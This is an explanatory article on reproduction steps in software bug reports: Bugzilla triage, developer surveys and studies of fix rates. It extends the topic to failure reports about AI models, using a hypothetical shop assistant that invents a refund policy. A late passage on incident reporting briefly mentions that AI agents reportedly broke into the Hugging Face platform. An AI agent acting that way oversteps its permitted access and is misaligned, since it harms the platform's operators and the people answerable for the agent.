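# Reproduction steps in failure reports, from software bugs to AI model failures

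## What is a failure report and what happens to it?

A failure report is a written account of something a computer program or an AI model did wrong, addressed to people who might be able to correct it. Software developers call such an account a bug report and usually keep it in a bug tracker, a database where every report has its own number and page. Many open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, also open their trackers to the public, so any user with an account can file a report and follow what happens to it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, uses a widely adopted tracker called Bugzilla, as did Eclipse, a programming environment that appears in much of the research. These public archives have given researchers two decades of material on which reports lead to a repair and what those reports contain. People now write similar reports about faults in AI models, which may fail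 on one attempt and work on the next.

Most people who file bug reports are ordinary users, though many are experienced developers, according to *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues, 2010), a survey of developers and reporters on three large projects. Their reports vary widely. Eclipse developers once received a report with the description "wqqwqw", and a Mozilla user filed one titled "GUI" with the comment "The page is too clumsy".

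### The parts of a bug report

A Bugzilla report has predefined fields, free text, attachments and links to other reports (Anvik, Hiew and Murphy, *Coping with an Open Bug Repository*, 2005). One example is *Search icon is not updated according to selected option* (vtamas, 2024), which describes a small fault in Firefox for Android. The search bar kept showing the wrong icon, or no icon, after the user switched search engines.

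The predefined fields sort the report. The product is Fenix (Mozilla's name for the Android browser), the component is Search, the version is Firefox 126 and the operating system is Android. The report's number and the reporter's name never change, but other fields, such as the person responsible for the repair, change as work proceeds. Outsiders easily confuse two of the fields, severity and priority. *Understanding a Bug*, a chapter of Bugzilla's official manual, defines severity as how bad the problem is, on a scale from "blocker" (the application is unusable) down to "trivial", and priority as the order in which the developers mean to deal with it.

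The free text starts with a one-line summary, which doubles as the title. The description follows, and vtamas kept closely to Mozilla's template for it. The steps to reproduce are the ordered actions that should make the failure happen again. In this report, the user starts with a fresh user profile, taps the search engine menu on the home screen, selects an engine and looks at the icon. The expected behaviour is that the icon changes to match the engine. In the observed behaviour, which Bugzilla calls "actual", the icon is missing for some engines, though only in dark mode, and for others the first icon does not change. vtamas also named three phones on which the fault appeared and reported that the build of 1 April 2024 worked while the build of 2 April did not. The page holds four attached files, including screen recordings.

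The comments that followed show how the report's details helped. Because the fault had appeared between two daily builds, one commenter could search the changes made in that interval and identify a possible cause. A developer then watched a recording and noticed that a second button appeared and disappeared as the user switched engines, which meant that the engine was changing and only the icon lagged behind. The developer traced the fault to a different change from the one first suspected. After a colleague's review and a patch, a tester confirmed the fix on the 8 April build, six days after the first bad build. This is a single, tidy report, so it is weak evidence of how often things go this well.

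### Triage and resolution

A new report enters Bugzilla with the status UNCONFIRMED or NEW, depending on the project. Someone then has to triage it, which means reading it and deciding whether it is valid, how urgent it is and who should handle it. In 2005, a Mozilla triager told Anvik and colleagues that almost 300 bugs a day needed triage.

Mozilla's *Triage for Bugzilla*, the policy for teams working on Firefox, assigns each component a named person responsible for triage. A defect counts as triaged once it has a component and a severity. The triager first checks whether an unconfirmed report has steps to reproduce. If it has none, the triager asks the reporter for them and may close the report as INCOMPLETE if the reporter doesn't answer. If the reporter has already shared everything they know and the developers have run out of ideas, the triager can mark the report "stalled" and leave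 it open.

After triage, a developer takes responsibility for the report, and its status becomes ASSIGNED. When the work ends, the status becomes RESOLVED and the report gets a resolution, a label that records why it closed. A tester who agrees with the outcome changes the status to VERIFIED. Anyone who later finds that the resolution was wrong can have the report REOPENED.

The meanings below come from Mozilla's *Bug Statuses*. The percentages are from Anvik and colleagues, who counted 18,165 reports on Eclipse 3.0 and 2,013 on Firefox 1.0, up to August 2005.

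| Label | Meaning | Eclipse | Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIXED | Developers have added a repair to the code and tested it | 40% | 11% |
| DUPLICATE | Another report already covers exactly the same problem | 20% | 30% |
| WORKSFORME | Developers could not make the failure happen, or it no longer happens | 8% | 13% |
| WONTFIX | The bug is real, but developers will never fix it | 5% | 2% |
| INVALID | The behaviour is not a bug | 6% | 11% |
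| LATER or REMIND | Labels for postponed reports | 3% | 0% |
| Still open | No resolution yet | 18% | 33% |

About half of the closed Eclipse reports were labelled FIXED, compared with roughly one in six for Firefox. These labels are an imperfect measure of report quality, because a report with another label may still be correct. A duplicate may describe a real fault well, but later than another report did, and a WONTFIX report has by definition identified a bug.

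WORKSFORME is the most important label for failures that come and go, and also the least clear. Mozilla's definition covers both failures that nobody could reproduce or explain from reading the code, and bugs that certainly existed but have since disappeared, probably because a fix to something else removed them. Users have complained about this for years. jruderman, in *"A Bug's Life Cycle" is misleading about WORKSFORME vs FIXED*, pointed out that the documentation mentioned only the failed attempts to reproduce a bug, while developers also used the label for bugs that had gone away for unknown reasons. netdragon, in *Add new WORKSNOW resolution for bmo*, proposed a separate label after a four-year-old bug disappeared and nobody knew how. The proposal stayed open for about ten years and was closed as WONTFIX. A count of WORKSFORME reports therefore includes both failures that only the reporter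 ever saw and failures that other people could once see too.

One of the official meanings of INCOMPLETE is that the description is vague and has no steps to reproduce. Under the rules, a report can therefore receive this label because its steps are missing, before any developer has looked for the fault.

### Reports that do not fit the template

Mozilla's *Bug Writing Guidelines* call reproduction steps the most important part of any report and say developers are very likely to fix a bug they can reproduce. Under the guidelines, reporters who can reproduce a problem only occasionally must provide additional information. If they can't reproduce it at all, there is "probably no use in reporting it" unless they have unique information about when it occurred. This advice comes from people who handle a lot of reports, but the guidelines give no figures to support it.

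Few reports follow the whole template. In *BugsRepo*, a dataset of Mozilla reports, Acharya and Ginde (2025) found that 12,614 of 119,585 reports, a little over one in ten, had all the recommended parts. They searched for the parts with text patterns, which are better at detecting the expected layout than useful content. Their example of a low-quality report shows the difference. For months, a Firefox user had found that menus opened and instantly closed again, "every now and again", until a restart cured them. The user had noticed that the restarts tended to coincide with updates being installed, suspected a link, described a day that seemed to contradict the theory, and offered to help find the cause. Acharya and Ginde class the report as poor because it does not follow the template, but it is hard to see what numbered steps the user could have written, since no sequence of actions reliably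 triggered the failure.

Such a reporter can say how often the problem occurs. Mozilla's old *Bugzilla Helper* form had a "Reproducibility" field that asked how often the reporter could reproduce the problem. This frequency was a secondary detail in a browser bug report, but it is one of the most important parts of a report about an AI model.

### The same kind of report for an AI model

In a hypothetical case, a kitchenware shop's website has a chat assistant built on an outside developer's language model. The assistant's instructions include the shop's 14-day limit on returns. An employee testing the assistant asks for a refund on a kettle bought three weeks ago. The assistant usually declines, which is correct, but sometimes it grants the refund under a "60-day satisfaction guarantee" that the shop has never offered. The employee sends the same message in 20 new chats, and the assistant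 cites the guarantee in three.

Set out in Bugzilla's format, the employee's report looks much like the one from vtamas:

| Part | Search icon in Firefox | Invented refund policy |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Nightly 126, build of 2 April 2024 | Assistant on the shop's website, with the date of the test; the page displays no model version |
| Steps | Open the search engine menu, select an engine, look at the icon | Open a new chat, ask for a refund on a kettle bought three weeks ago |
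| Expected | The icon matches the selected engine | The assistant declines and cites the 14-day limit |
| Observed | The icon is missing or does not change | The assistant grants a refund under a "60-day guarantee" |
| How often | No count; one symptom appears only in dark mode | 3 of 20 chats |
| Attachments | Screen recordings | Transcripts (full records) of all 20 chats |

The count row has no real counterpart in the browser report because of how a language model produces text. The model works in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software running the model then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. This random choice is called sampling. Suppose the reply has reached "We accept returns within", and the model gives "14" a probability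 of 0.85, "60" a probability of 0.10 and "30" a probability of 0.05. Then 15% of the replies that get this far will go wrong at the next word, even with the same prompt and model. The error also tends to grow, because the model computes all later tokens from text that now contains "60", which could naturally lead to a sentence about a generous guarantee. With these probabilities, a developer who tries the employee's message once has an 85% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Sampling is enough to make one prompt give different outputs, though it is not the only cause.

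In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) note that models also differ from ordinary software in that everyone expects them to make some mistakes. A report that one unwanted email got through is of little use to the maker of a spam filter, but a report showing an easy way to get any email through is valuable. They also acknowledge that some outputs are unacceptable even once, so the number of failures that makes a report worth acting on depends on the case.

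### Flaws, incidents and who hears about them

The terms for AI failures are not yet settled. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An incident is an event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. The employee's 20 test chats reveal a flaw. An incident occurs if the assistant promises the guarantee to a customer, who then pays to post the kettle back and gets no refund.

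Other definitions differ. Cattell and colleagues had earlier defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, which assumes that somebody has stated them. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) define "incident" more narrowly in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An incident must lead to harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A breach of the shop's own policy that caused none of these harms would not qualify.

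Unlike vtamas, the employee also has to decide where to send the report, because the shop controls the assistant's instructions and the developer controls the model. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have their own reporting channel and form for their own systems. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database accept reports about any system, as do coordinating bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center, which has long passed reports of security weaknesses between finders and software makers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Their system, FLARE-AI, is meant to send one report to every party concerned, but Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledged in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivered to only a few organisations at its release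 in July 2026.

Evaluators, who test models and report the results, often write such reports. One evaluator, Transluce, uses reproducibility as one criterion for sorting failures. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* reserves the term "security vulnerability" for a reproducible weakness that malicious actors could exploit and that has a feasible technical fix. Transluce gives developers advance notice of these vulnerabilities. Most problems with a model's behaviour go into a separate category, "behavioral flaws", which would surely include the invented refund policy.

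Governments also receive some reports, mostly of serious incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that Californian officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

### The question in testable form

Mozilla's advice to reporters implies that reports with certain features, above all clear steps to reproduce, get through triage sooner and end as FIXED more often than comparable reports without them. It also hints at a likely reason, which is that steps let a developer trigger the failure at will, watch the program as it fails, find and change the faulty code, and repeat the steps to check the repair. If that is right, the advantage should be largest where the developer can repeat the failure, and should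 shrink or vanish where the steps do not work. If good steps are instead mainly a sign of an experienced reporter or an easy bug, the advantage should fade once researchers compare reports of similar bugs by similar people.

For models, the matching test is whether a developer who receives the kettle report can reproduce the invented guarantee at about the same rate as the employee did, trace it to something that can be changed, and measure a lower rate afterwards. Any of these steps could fail. The website may have moved to another model version without notice, and Cattell and colleagues observe that the remedy may be to retrain the model or redefine its purpose rather than correct a faulty line of code. So the question has three parts: which features of a report predict triage and repair in software, what mechanism explains this, and whether that mechanism exists for AI models.

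## What do developers need from a bug report, and what do reporters supply?

Zimmermann and colleagues asked experienced developers on the open-source projects Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla which parts of a bug report matter. They put matching questions to people who report bugs to the same projects, and found that reporters mostly know what developers want but often don't supply it.

### How the survey worked

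The researchers emailed 872 developers who had each been responsible for at least 50 bug reports. They also emailed 1,354 reporters who had each filed at least 25 reports and had never been responsible for fixing one. Among those whose addresses worked, about a fifth of the developers (156) and about a quarter of the reporters (310) replied.

The questionnaire listed 16 items that a bug report might contain, such as steps to reproduce, screenshots and the type of hardware. Developers ticked every item they had ever used when fixing bugs, then chose up to three that had helped them most. Reporters ticked every item they had ever provided, then chose up to three that were hardest to provide and up to three that they thought developers would find most relevant.

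The researchers discarded every response with contradictory answers, which left 130 developers and 215 reporters. A developer's answers would be contradictory if, for example, they chose stack traces as most helpful without having ticked them as used. Almost a third of the reporters failed this check, perhaps because many hurried through the form.

The researchers scored the importance of each item as a fraction:

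importance = (developers who had used the item and chose it as one of the most helpful) ÷ (developers who had used the item)

If 100 developers had used screenshots and 26 of them put screenshots in their top three, the importance of screenshots would be 26%. The score only counts people who had used an item, so an item that helps with only a few kinds of bug can still rank highly. A low score doesn't mean an item is useless, because each developer could choose only three.

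### What developers find most helpful

Stack traces and test cases are two of the highest-scoring items. A stack trace is a machine-recorded list of the functions that were active when a program failed. A test case is a small piece of code or input that triggers the failure. The percentages below come from the first version of the paper, which Zimmermann and colleagues published in 2008 with Nicolas Bettenburg as first author. The researchers calculated difficulty the same way as importance, as the share of reporters who had provided an item and put it among the three hardest.

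| Item | Importance to developers | Reporters who thought it most relevant | Difficulty for reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce | 83% | 78% | 51% |
| Stack traces | 57% | 33% | 24% |
| Test cases | 51% | 43% | 75% |
| Observed behaviour | 33% | 33% | 2% |
| Screenshots | 26% | 5% | 8% |
| Expected behaviour | 22% | 22% | 3% |
| Code examples | 14% | 9% | 43% |
| Version | 12% | 12% | 1% |
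| Component | 3% | 4% | 22% |
| Severity | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Steps to reproduce came first by a wide margin. Expected behaviour scored surprisingly low, given that it was among the items developers used most. One likely reason is that developers can often work it out themselves. If a report says that the search icon in Firefox did not change, the expected behaviour is obvious. The kettle report would need to state it, because a model developer could not know that the shop's limit on returns is 14 days.

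Developers also chose from a list of 21 problems with reports, which the researchers scored in the same way. Errors in the steps to reproduce were the most severe problem. Of the developers who had met them, 79% put them among the three problems that delayed them most. Incomplete information followed at 74% and was by far the most common problem. Wrong observed behaviour scored 48%, and duplicate reports 10%. Judging by these scores, wrong steps seem at least as bad as missing information, although one developer commented that the biggest causes of delay were "not wrong information, but absent information".

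Correct steps can still be too much work for developers to follow. One developer wrote that a bug would have to be quite serious to get attention if its steps took more than an hour or so to set up. Another often postponed bugs that required installing unfamiliar software.

The ranking also varied between projects. Nearly all the Eclipse and Mozilla developers had used steps to reproduce, but fewer Apache developers had, and few considered them important. Many had used test cases instead. Apache's users tend to be more technical, and a programmer can use a test case in place of written steps. Only 28 Apache developers gave consistent answers, so this difference is uncertain.

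### Reporters know what developers want

Zimmermann and colleagues measured the mismatch between the two groups by ranking the 16 items in several ways and calculating Spearman's rank correlation between the rankings. This correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Developers' ranking | Reporters' ranking | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
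| Items they have used | Items they have provided | 0.321 |
| Items they find most helpful | Items they have provided | −0.035 |
| Items they find most helpful | Items they think developers find most relevant | 0.839 |

The last row suggests that reporters mostly know what developers need. The only notable disagreement was about screenshots, which reporters undervalued. The researchers blame the difficulty of collecting the information, and the difficulty scores support this explanation. Test cases were the hardest item to provide, and few reporters had provided any. Stack traces are often hidden in log files that ordinary users don't know about. Even steps to reproduce were among the three hardest items for half of the reporters who had provided them, though these reporters had each submitted at least 25 reports. One wished for a tool that would tell them what they had done to get into a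 faulty state.

Steps to reproduce were at the top of both rankings despite the correlation of −0.035, so experienced reporters were not neglecting the item that developers wanted most. The rankings disagreed on other items. For example, nearly all reporters had provided the product and the operating system, which developers rarely found most helpful. These are standard fields in a bug tracker, so part of the mismatch probably reflects which fields the forms include. A correlation across only 16 items is also imprecise, and a value of 0.321 could easily arise between two unrelated rankings.

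Reporters' claims that they provide steps don't contradict developers' complaints that information is missing. The reporters were saying only that they had provided steps at some point, which someone with 25 reports could say after doing it once. The developers were describing reports from everybody, including people who file a single report and never return.

### How far the survey can be trusted

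Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were experienced volunteers, who may care more than most about report quality. Most of the reporters' responses also came from Mozilla, which accounted for 153 of the 215 consistent ones.

A more basic limit is that the survey recorded what developers say they prefer. The researchers partly tested these preferences by asking participants to rate real reports from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). They then examined the five reports on each project that developers rated highest and the five that reporters rated highest. The developers' favourites tended to contain code or stack traces and to describe the environment in which the error occurred, while reporters tended to favour clear steps and observed and expected behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the questionnaire results, though a handful of reports per project is too small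 a sample to overturn them.

The team also used the developers' ratings to train Cuezilla, a prototype that scores a new report and suggests what to add. Readability and the presence of a list were among the best predictors of a high rating on all three projects. But the best versions sorted only 43% to 50% of reports correctly into bad, neutral and good, when guessing would get about a third right. The features Cuezilla measures therefore capture only part of what developers see in a good report. These results don't show whether good reports lead to repairs, which the researchers examined separately in 150,000 reports.

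The survey's main result holds outside open source. For *Survey Reproduction of Defect Reporting in Industrial Software Development*, Laukkanen and Mäntylä (2011) asked 142 developers in six industrial organisations similar questions, and 74 responded. Steps to reproduce and observed behaviour were again highly important. Three items missing from the original list were also highly important: the affected part of the application, the application's configuration and the data it was operating on. The first resembles the "component" field, which scored only 3% in the earlier survey, so the wording of a list or the kind of project may considerably affect how developers rate the less important items.

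### What reports contain

Finding out how often reports include steps means reading a lot of them. Chaparro, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Missing Information in Bug Descriptions*, did this for 2,912 reports from nine projects, including Eclipse, Firefox, Facebook and the Apache web server. Two people read each report and a third settled any disagreement. They found that:

- 93.5% described the observed behaviour
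- 51.4% contained steps to reproduce
- 35.2% described the expected behaviour
- 22.1% contained all three

The readers counted only explicit statements. "The system does not work" was too vague to count as observed behaviour, and expected behaviour did not count if they had to infer it. In 24% of cases, the first two readers disagreed about whether a report contained any steps, often because the only candidate was a single sentence such as "when I click on apache.exe it returns an error like this". The 51.4% figure therefore depends on how much detail counts as a step.

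Projects differed widely. Steps appeared in 76.4% of Firefox reports but only 28.7% of reports on the Apache web server, which is consistent with the low value that Apache developers placed on them. Chaparro and colleagues attribute Firefox's high figure to its template, which asks for steps and expected behaviour. The evidence for this explanation is stronger for expected behaviour, which appeared in 67.4% of Firefox reports and no more than 37% of reports for any other project. The gap was much smaller for steps, which appeared in 72.8% of reports on the office suite LibreOffice.

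The 22.1% of reports with all three parts is about twice the share of complete reports that Acharya and Ginde found at Mozilla. Their figure is probably lower in part because they relied on text patterns. Chaparro and colleagues built a detector that looked for keywords and numbered lists, and it missed the steps in 530 of the 911 test reports that contained them. Many reporters write their steps as ordinary prose, and simple patterns miss these even though a person would recognise them easily.

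### Steps with gaps in them

A report can contain steps and still leave out much of what a developer has to do. Johnson, Mahmud and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation into the Reproduction of Bug Reports for Android Apps*, compared the written steps in 180 reports with the actions needed to trigger the failures. One report about GnuCash, an app for tracking finances, concerned a long press that brought up a keyboard when it should have opened a menu. The reporter wrote five steps, one of them optional:

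1. Navigate to the Transactions screen
2. Tap the Add button
3. Enter a description (optional)
4. Focus the Amount input
5. Long press to bring up the menu

Reproducing the failure took 13 actions. The first step in the report covered three of them, and steps 2, 4 and 5 covered one each. The report omitted the other seven.

Of the reports, 92% lacked at least one necessary step, and 74% had a step that required several actions. The discussion below the report supplied further useful information in 19% of cases.

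Yet Johnson and colleagues had reproduced all 180 failures. They selected only reports for which this was possible, so the study can't show how many other reports failed because their gaps were too wide. When the written steps ran out, they found the missing actions by trial and error in the app. A bug can therefore be reproduced despite gaps in the steps, but filling them takes time. It probably takes the app's own developers less time, since someone who works on GnuCash every day already knows how to reach the Transactions screen.

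### Checking steps automatically

If reporters leave things out because they are hard to supply, a tool that points out the gaps might help. Chaparro, Bernal-Cárdenas and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Quality of the Steps to Reproduce in Bug Reports*, built one for Android apps, called Euler. It works in four stages:

1. Euler finds the sentences that contain steps and reduces each step to an action and an object, such as "create" and "entry".
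2. It explores the app automatically, tapping and typing, and builds a map of the screens and the actions that lead from one to another.
3. It starts at the app's opening screen and looks for an action on the map that matches each written step in turn.
4. It labels the step. A step that matches one action is high quality, one that matches several is ambiguous, and one that matches nothing has a vocabulary mismatch. If the matching action is several screens away, Euler takes the shortest route there and lists the actions along it as missing steps.

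For a report on a conference-schedule app, Euler matched the step "Add favorites" to a button but listed two taps the user would need to make first. It marked "Select event" as ambiguous because a user could tap the event or press and hold it. It found no match in the app for "Remove event in event details screen".

The researchers tested Euler on 24 reports from six apps. Graduate students first reproduced the bugs, or followed the steps as far as they could, and wrote down every action to produce an ideal list of steps for each report. The reports contained 88 written steps. The researchers judged 68 of them clear, 16 ambiguous and 4 worded in a way that did not fit the app. Another 158 steps were missing, or 6.6 per report. Missing steps were a much bigger problem than bad wording, even though the researchers had already excluded reports with no steps.

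Euler found 98% of the written steps, and human judges agreed with 73% of its labels. It was less reliable on missing steps. It found 92 of the 158 (58%), and about two in three of its 293 suggestions were wrong. Some were set-up actions that had nothing to do with the bug. An early mistake could also send Euler to the wrong screen and spoil the rest of its analysis. In 83% of their answers, the judges still thought the feedback was likely to help users write better reports, but Chaparro and colleagues did not test whether it would.

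Later tools use language models. In *Combining Language and App UI Analysis for the Automated Assessment of Bug Reproduction Steps*, Mahmud, Saha and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to match written steps to a similar map of the app. On 21 reports, their tool, AstroBR, had an F1 score 25.2% higher than Euler's for labelling steps and 71.4% higher for identifying missing ones. The F1 score falls when a tool misses items or raises false alarms. These are relative gains on a small sample, but the larger one came where Euler was weakest.

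Language models also bring the new risk of invented steps. *Can We Enhance Bug Report Quality Using LLMs?* (2025) tested whether models could detect that sections had been removed from reports. Two of the models, Qwen and Mistral, correctly identified missing steps in over 70% of cases. But they also tended to fill gaps with guesses based on the rest of the report, when they should have told the user that something was missing. Models sometimes added information of their own when they rewrote steps. An invented step could be worse than a missing one, because developers rated errors in the steps as the most severe problem.

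Better steps can help a software agent reproduce more bugs. *Automatically Enhancing the Quality of Android App Bug Reports* (2026) presents BugScribe, a tool that rewrites reports, and an experiment in which an agent tried to reproduce bugs from different versions of the same reports. With BugScribe's versions, the agent reproduced 68.3% of the bugs, substantially more than with the originals. It carried out 91.6% of the steps, compared with 66.2% to 81.5% for the originals and other tools' versions. It often got stuck on vague instructions in the originals, such as "Navigate to the Advanced Editor".

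The improvement is good evidence that clearer and more complete steps help a reader trigger a failure. The bugs were the same each time, so neither an easier bug nor a more experienced reporter can explain the improvement. A developer who already knows where to find the Advanced Editor would probably benefit less than the agent did.

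## Do reports with clear reproduction steps get fixed more often or sooner?

Reports with clear reproduction steps probably do get fixed more often or sooner, but the evidence is thin and the effect looks small. In large archives, reports that contain stack traces, error messages or code tend to do better than those that don't. The most direct estimate for reproduction steps comes from *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (Alam, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which found that reports mentioning reproduction closed at a rate about 10% higher than similar reports that didn't.

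The answer depends largely on whether success means prompt triage, eventual repair or quick repair. A team can triage a report within an hour, agree that the bug is real and then leave it open for years. The kinds of reports most likely to be closed can also take longer to close. Alam and colleagues studied Galaxy, a web platform on which scientists run data analyses. Its developers closed 71% of reports about software dependencies (the outside packages that Galaxy needs), the highest share for any topic, in a median of 45 days. They closed 65% of reports about authentication and runtime problems, in a median of seven days.

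### Mining 150,000 reports

Zimmermann and colleagues used software to detect what was in 50,000 reports from each of Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. They looked only at the original description and files the reporter attached within 15 minutes of filing, to exclude material from the later discussion.

To study whether developers fixed a bug at all, they sorted the reports into FIXED, DUPLICATE and everything else. For items that are present or absent, such as a stack trace, they used a chi-square test, which compares the counts in each group with the counts expected if the item and the resolution were unrelated. For scores on a scale, such as readability, they used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether one group's scores tend to rank higher than another's. To study speed, they compared the lifetimes of FIXED reports with and without each item. For readability, they compared bugs that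 developers resolved quickly with those they resolved slowly, using a cutoff of an hour, a day or a week.

They highlighted three results:

- Developers fixed bugs sooner when the report had a stack trace, on all three projects.
- Reports that were easier to read had shorter lifetimes, again on all three projects.
- Reports with code samples were more likely to end as FIXED, but only at Mozilla.

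Reports with stack traces or simpler language were also more likely to be resolved as FIXED. A formula measured simplicity by using word and sentence length to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs.

The researchers reported that each result was statistically significant at the 5% level, but they gave no effect sizes. With so many reports, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. Suppose half of a project's 50,000 reports have some feature, and developers fix 41% of those and 40% of the rest. That difference would be significant, but too small for reporters to notice. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a study by Weimer that found a larger effect. Developers were three times as likely to address automatically generated reports if these came with a patch. However, a patch is a proposed repair, so part of the developer's work is already done.

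The highlighted results do not include steps to reproduce, although developers in the survey had ranked them first. The software could detect steps only through two indirect signs. The first was an itemised list, meaning several consecutive lines that began with a number, a dash or a similar mark. A list of phone models counted as much as a list of actions. The second was a keyword score averaged over five groups of words, only one of which concerned steps. A report got full marks for that group if it contained one word such as "steps" or "repro", whether or not any steps followed. Steps written as ordinary prose may show neither sign.

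The study could therefore easily have missed a real benefit. O'Reilly's *Not All Bug Reports Get Fixed*, a later account of the same work, lists code samples, stack traces, patches and screenshots as the items tested and does not mention reproduction steps.

### Highly rated reports did not close sooner

Zimmermann and colleagues also used developers' ratings of 289 reports to check whether higher-rated reports had shorter lifetimes, and found almost no relationship. The rank correlations between rating and lifetime were between 0.002 and 0.068 in size, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match.

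Their explanation is that urgency and difficulty matter more than the writing. Developers may rush to fix an urgent problem even if the report is poor, while a well-written report can describe a complicated bug that takes months to fix. This is plausible, and it fits the survey comments about postponing bugs that take a long time to set up.

With only about 100 rated reports per project, however, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2. The result rules out a strong link between quality and speed, but a weak one could still exist. It is also compatible with the finding about stack traces, because a sample of 50,000 can reveal an effect too small to detect in a sample of 100.

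### How well a report's content predicts its fate

Other researchers had measured a report's quality by how quickly it was handled. In *Modeling bug report quality*, Hooimeijer and Weimer (2007) built a statistical model from the surface features of over 27,000 Firefox reports to predict whether developers would triage a report within a given time. "Triage" here probably covers much more than the first sorting of reports, because Zimmermann and colleagues describe the outcome as the time until a report was resolved.

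Hooimeijer and Weimer say in their summary that Firefox developers fixed bugs faster when the reports were easy to read or had many comments, and slower when the reports had attachments. The attachment result looks odd, since the screen recordings in vtamas's report helped a developer find the fault. Perhaps people tend to attach files to reports of complicated bugs.

Under Mozilla's rules, a triager may close an unconfirmed report as INCOMPLETE if the reporter doesn't provide reproduction steps when asked. This is the clearest link between steps and triage in the narrow sense.

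The largest study of report lifetimes suggests that which fields a reporter fills in matters very little. Dal Sasso, Mocci and colleagues (2016), in *What Makes a Satisficing Bug Report?*, collected 664,922 reports from Mozilla and Apache projects. They recorded which fields were filled in and trained several algorithms to predict whether a report's lifetime was under a day, under a week, under a month or longer. The four groups were equal in size, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

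| Information given to the algorithms | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Fields common to all trackers | 27% |
| Plus the number of words in the title and description | 28–29% |
| Plus fields specific to Bugzilla or to Apache's tracker, JIRA | 36–42% |
| Plus fields that individual projects had added | 36–42% |

The improvement in the third row may have little to do with better reporting. Fields that exist in only one tracker show which tracker a report came from, and reports lasted an average of 239 days in Bugzilla and 166 in JIRA. Dal Sasso and colleagues concluded that filling in more fields had little relation to a shorter lifetime, although reports with longer descriptions tended to be fixed sooner. Their method couldn't isolate the effect of reproduction steps, which are part of the description. They also acknowledged that trivial bugs and reports of things that aren't bugs close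 fastest.

Alam and colleagues came closer to measuring steps, and they analyzed whether reports were closed and how quickly as separate questions. They studied 11,762 reports from GitHub, a code-hosting site where reports are called issues. Developers had closed 66% of them. To analyze whether issues were closed, the researchers calculated an odds ratio for each feature, adjusted for the others. To analyze speed, they calculated a hazard ratio, which compares how likely two issues are to close at any given moment if both are still open. For both ratios, a value of 1 means no difference.

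| Feature of the issue | Closed at all (odds ratio) | Speed of closing (hazard ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers assigned it to a planned release or goal | 3.09 | 1.65 |
| Labelled as a bug | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Mentions an error | 1.34 | 1.21 |
| Contains a block of code | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| Mentions reproduction | Not among the links listed | 1.10 |

The odds ratio of 1.34 means that developers closed 70% of the issues that mention errors and 64% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for reproduction runs from 1.02 to 1.19, so the true association could be negligible or nearly twice as large as the estimate. Mentions of the software version, commands and system details had no significant link with speed. All the features together predicted closure poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.082, where 0 means predicting no better than the overall closure rate alone.

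These figures also include feature requests, which need no reproduction steps, and issues can be closed without being fixed. The software that searched the text could presumably detect only whether an issue mentioned reproduction, not whether the steps worked. These problems would tend to make any real effect of good steps harder to detect.

On Galaxy, reports with longer text were less likely to be closed, although Dal Sasso and colleagues' result for descriptions would suggest the opposite. Length is probably a poor guide to content, since a long report may be thorough or may describe several problems at once.

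### Why these correlations don't show cause

A feature of a report can be correlated with quick repair without contributing to it, because at least four things affect both the report and the repair.

Bug severity could also explain why reports with stack traces are fixed sooner. Crashes often produce stack traces automatically, and developers have good reason to fix crashes first, so these reports would be fixed sooner even if no developer read the traces. In a study of Eclipse cited by Zimmermann and colleagues, Panjer found that severity was among the factors that most affected a bug's lifetime.

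Another factor is how easy the bug is. A failure that occurs every time someone presses a button is easy to describe in steps, and probably also easy to find and fix. Suppose a project receives reports of 100 easy bugs and 100 hard ones, and its developers fix 70% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, regardless of what the reports contain. Reporters supply steps for 80 of the easy bugs and 40 of the hard ones.

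| | Easy bugs | Hard bugs | Total fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With steps | 56 of 80 fixed | 12 of 40 fixed | 68 of 120 (57%) |
| Without steps | 14 of 20 fixed | 18 of 60 fixed | 32 of 80 (40%) |

The steps appear to raise the chance of a repair by 17 percentage points, although in this example they do nothing at all.

A skilled reporter may write better steps, choose more important bugs to report and already have the developers' trust. Developers also ask questions about bugs they care about, which adds comments and detail to the reports. The strongest predictor on Galaxy was whether developers had scheduled an issue, which reflects their plans more than the reporter's writing. *What Drives Issue Resolution Speed?* (Alam and Roy, 2025), an earlier study of 21,116 issues from several similar systems, found that issues closed faster if developers had labelled and assigned them. On Galaxy,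 assigned issues also closed faster, but labelled ones closed more slowly.

Confounding can also hide a real benefit. *Beyond Textual Issues* (2019) examined the thumbs-up and other reactions that users can add to GitHub issues. Bugs with reactions took longer to close than others, by about half a standard deviation. Reactions are unlikely to make a bug harder to fix, and the study's explanation is that these bugs are more complex. If complex bugs also attract more careful reports, comparing closing times will understate how much careful reports help.

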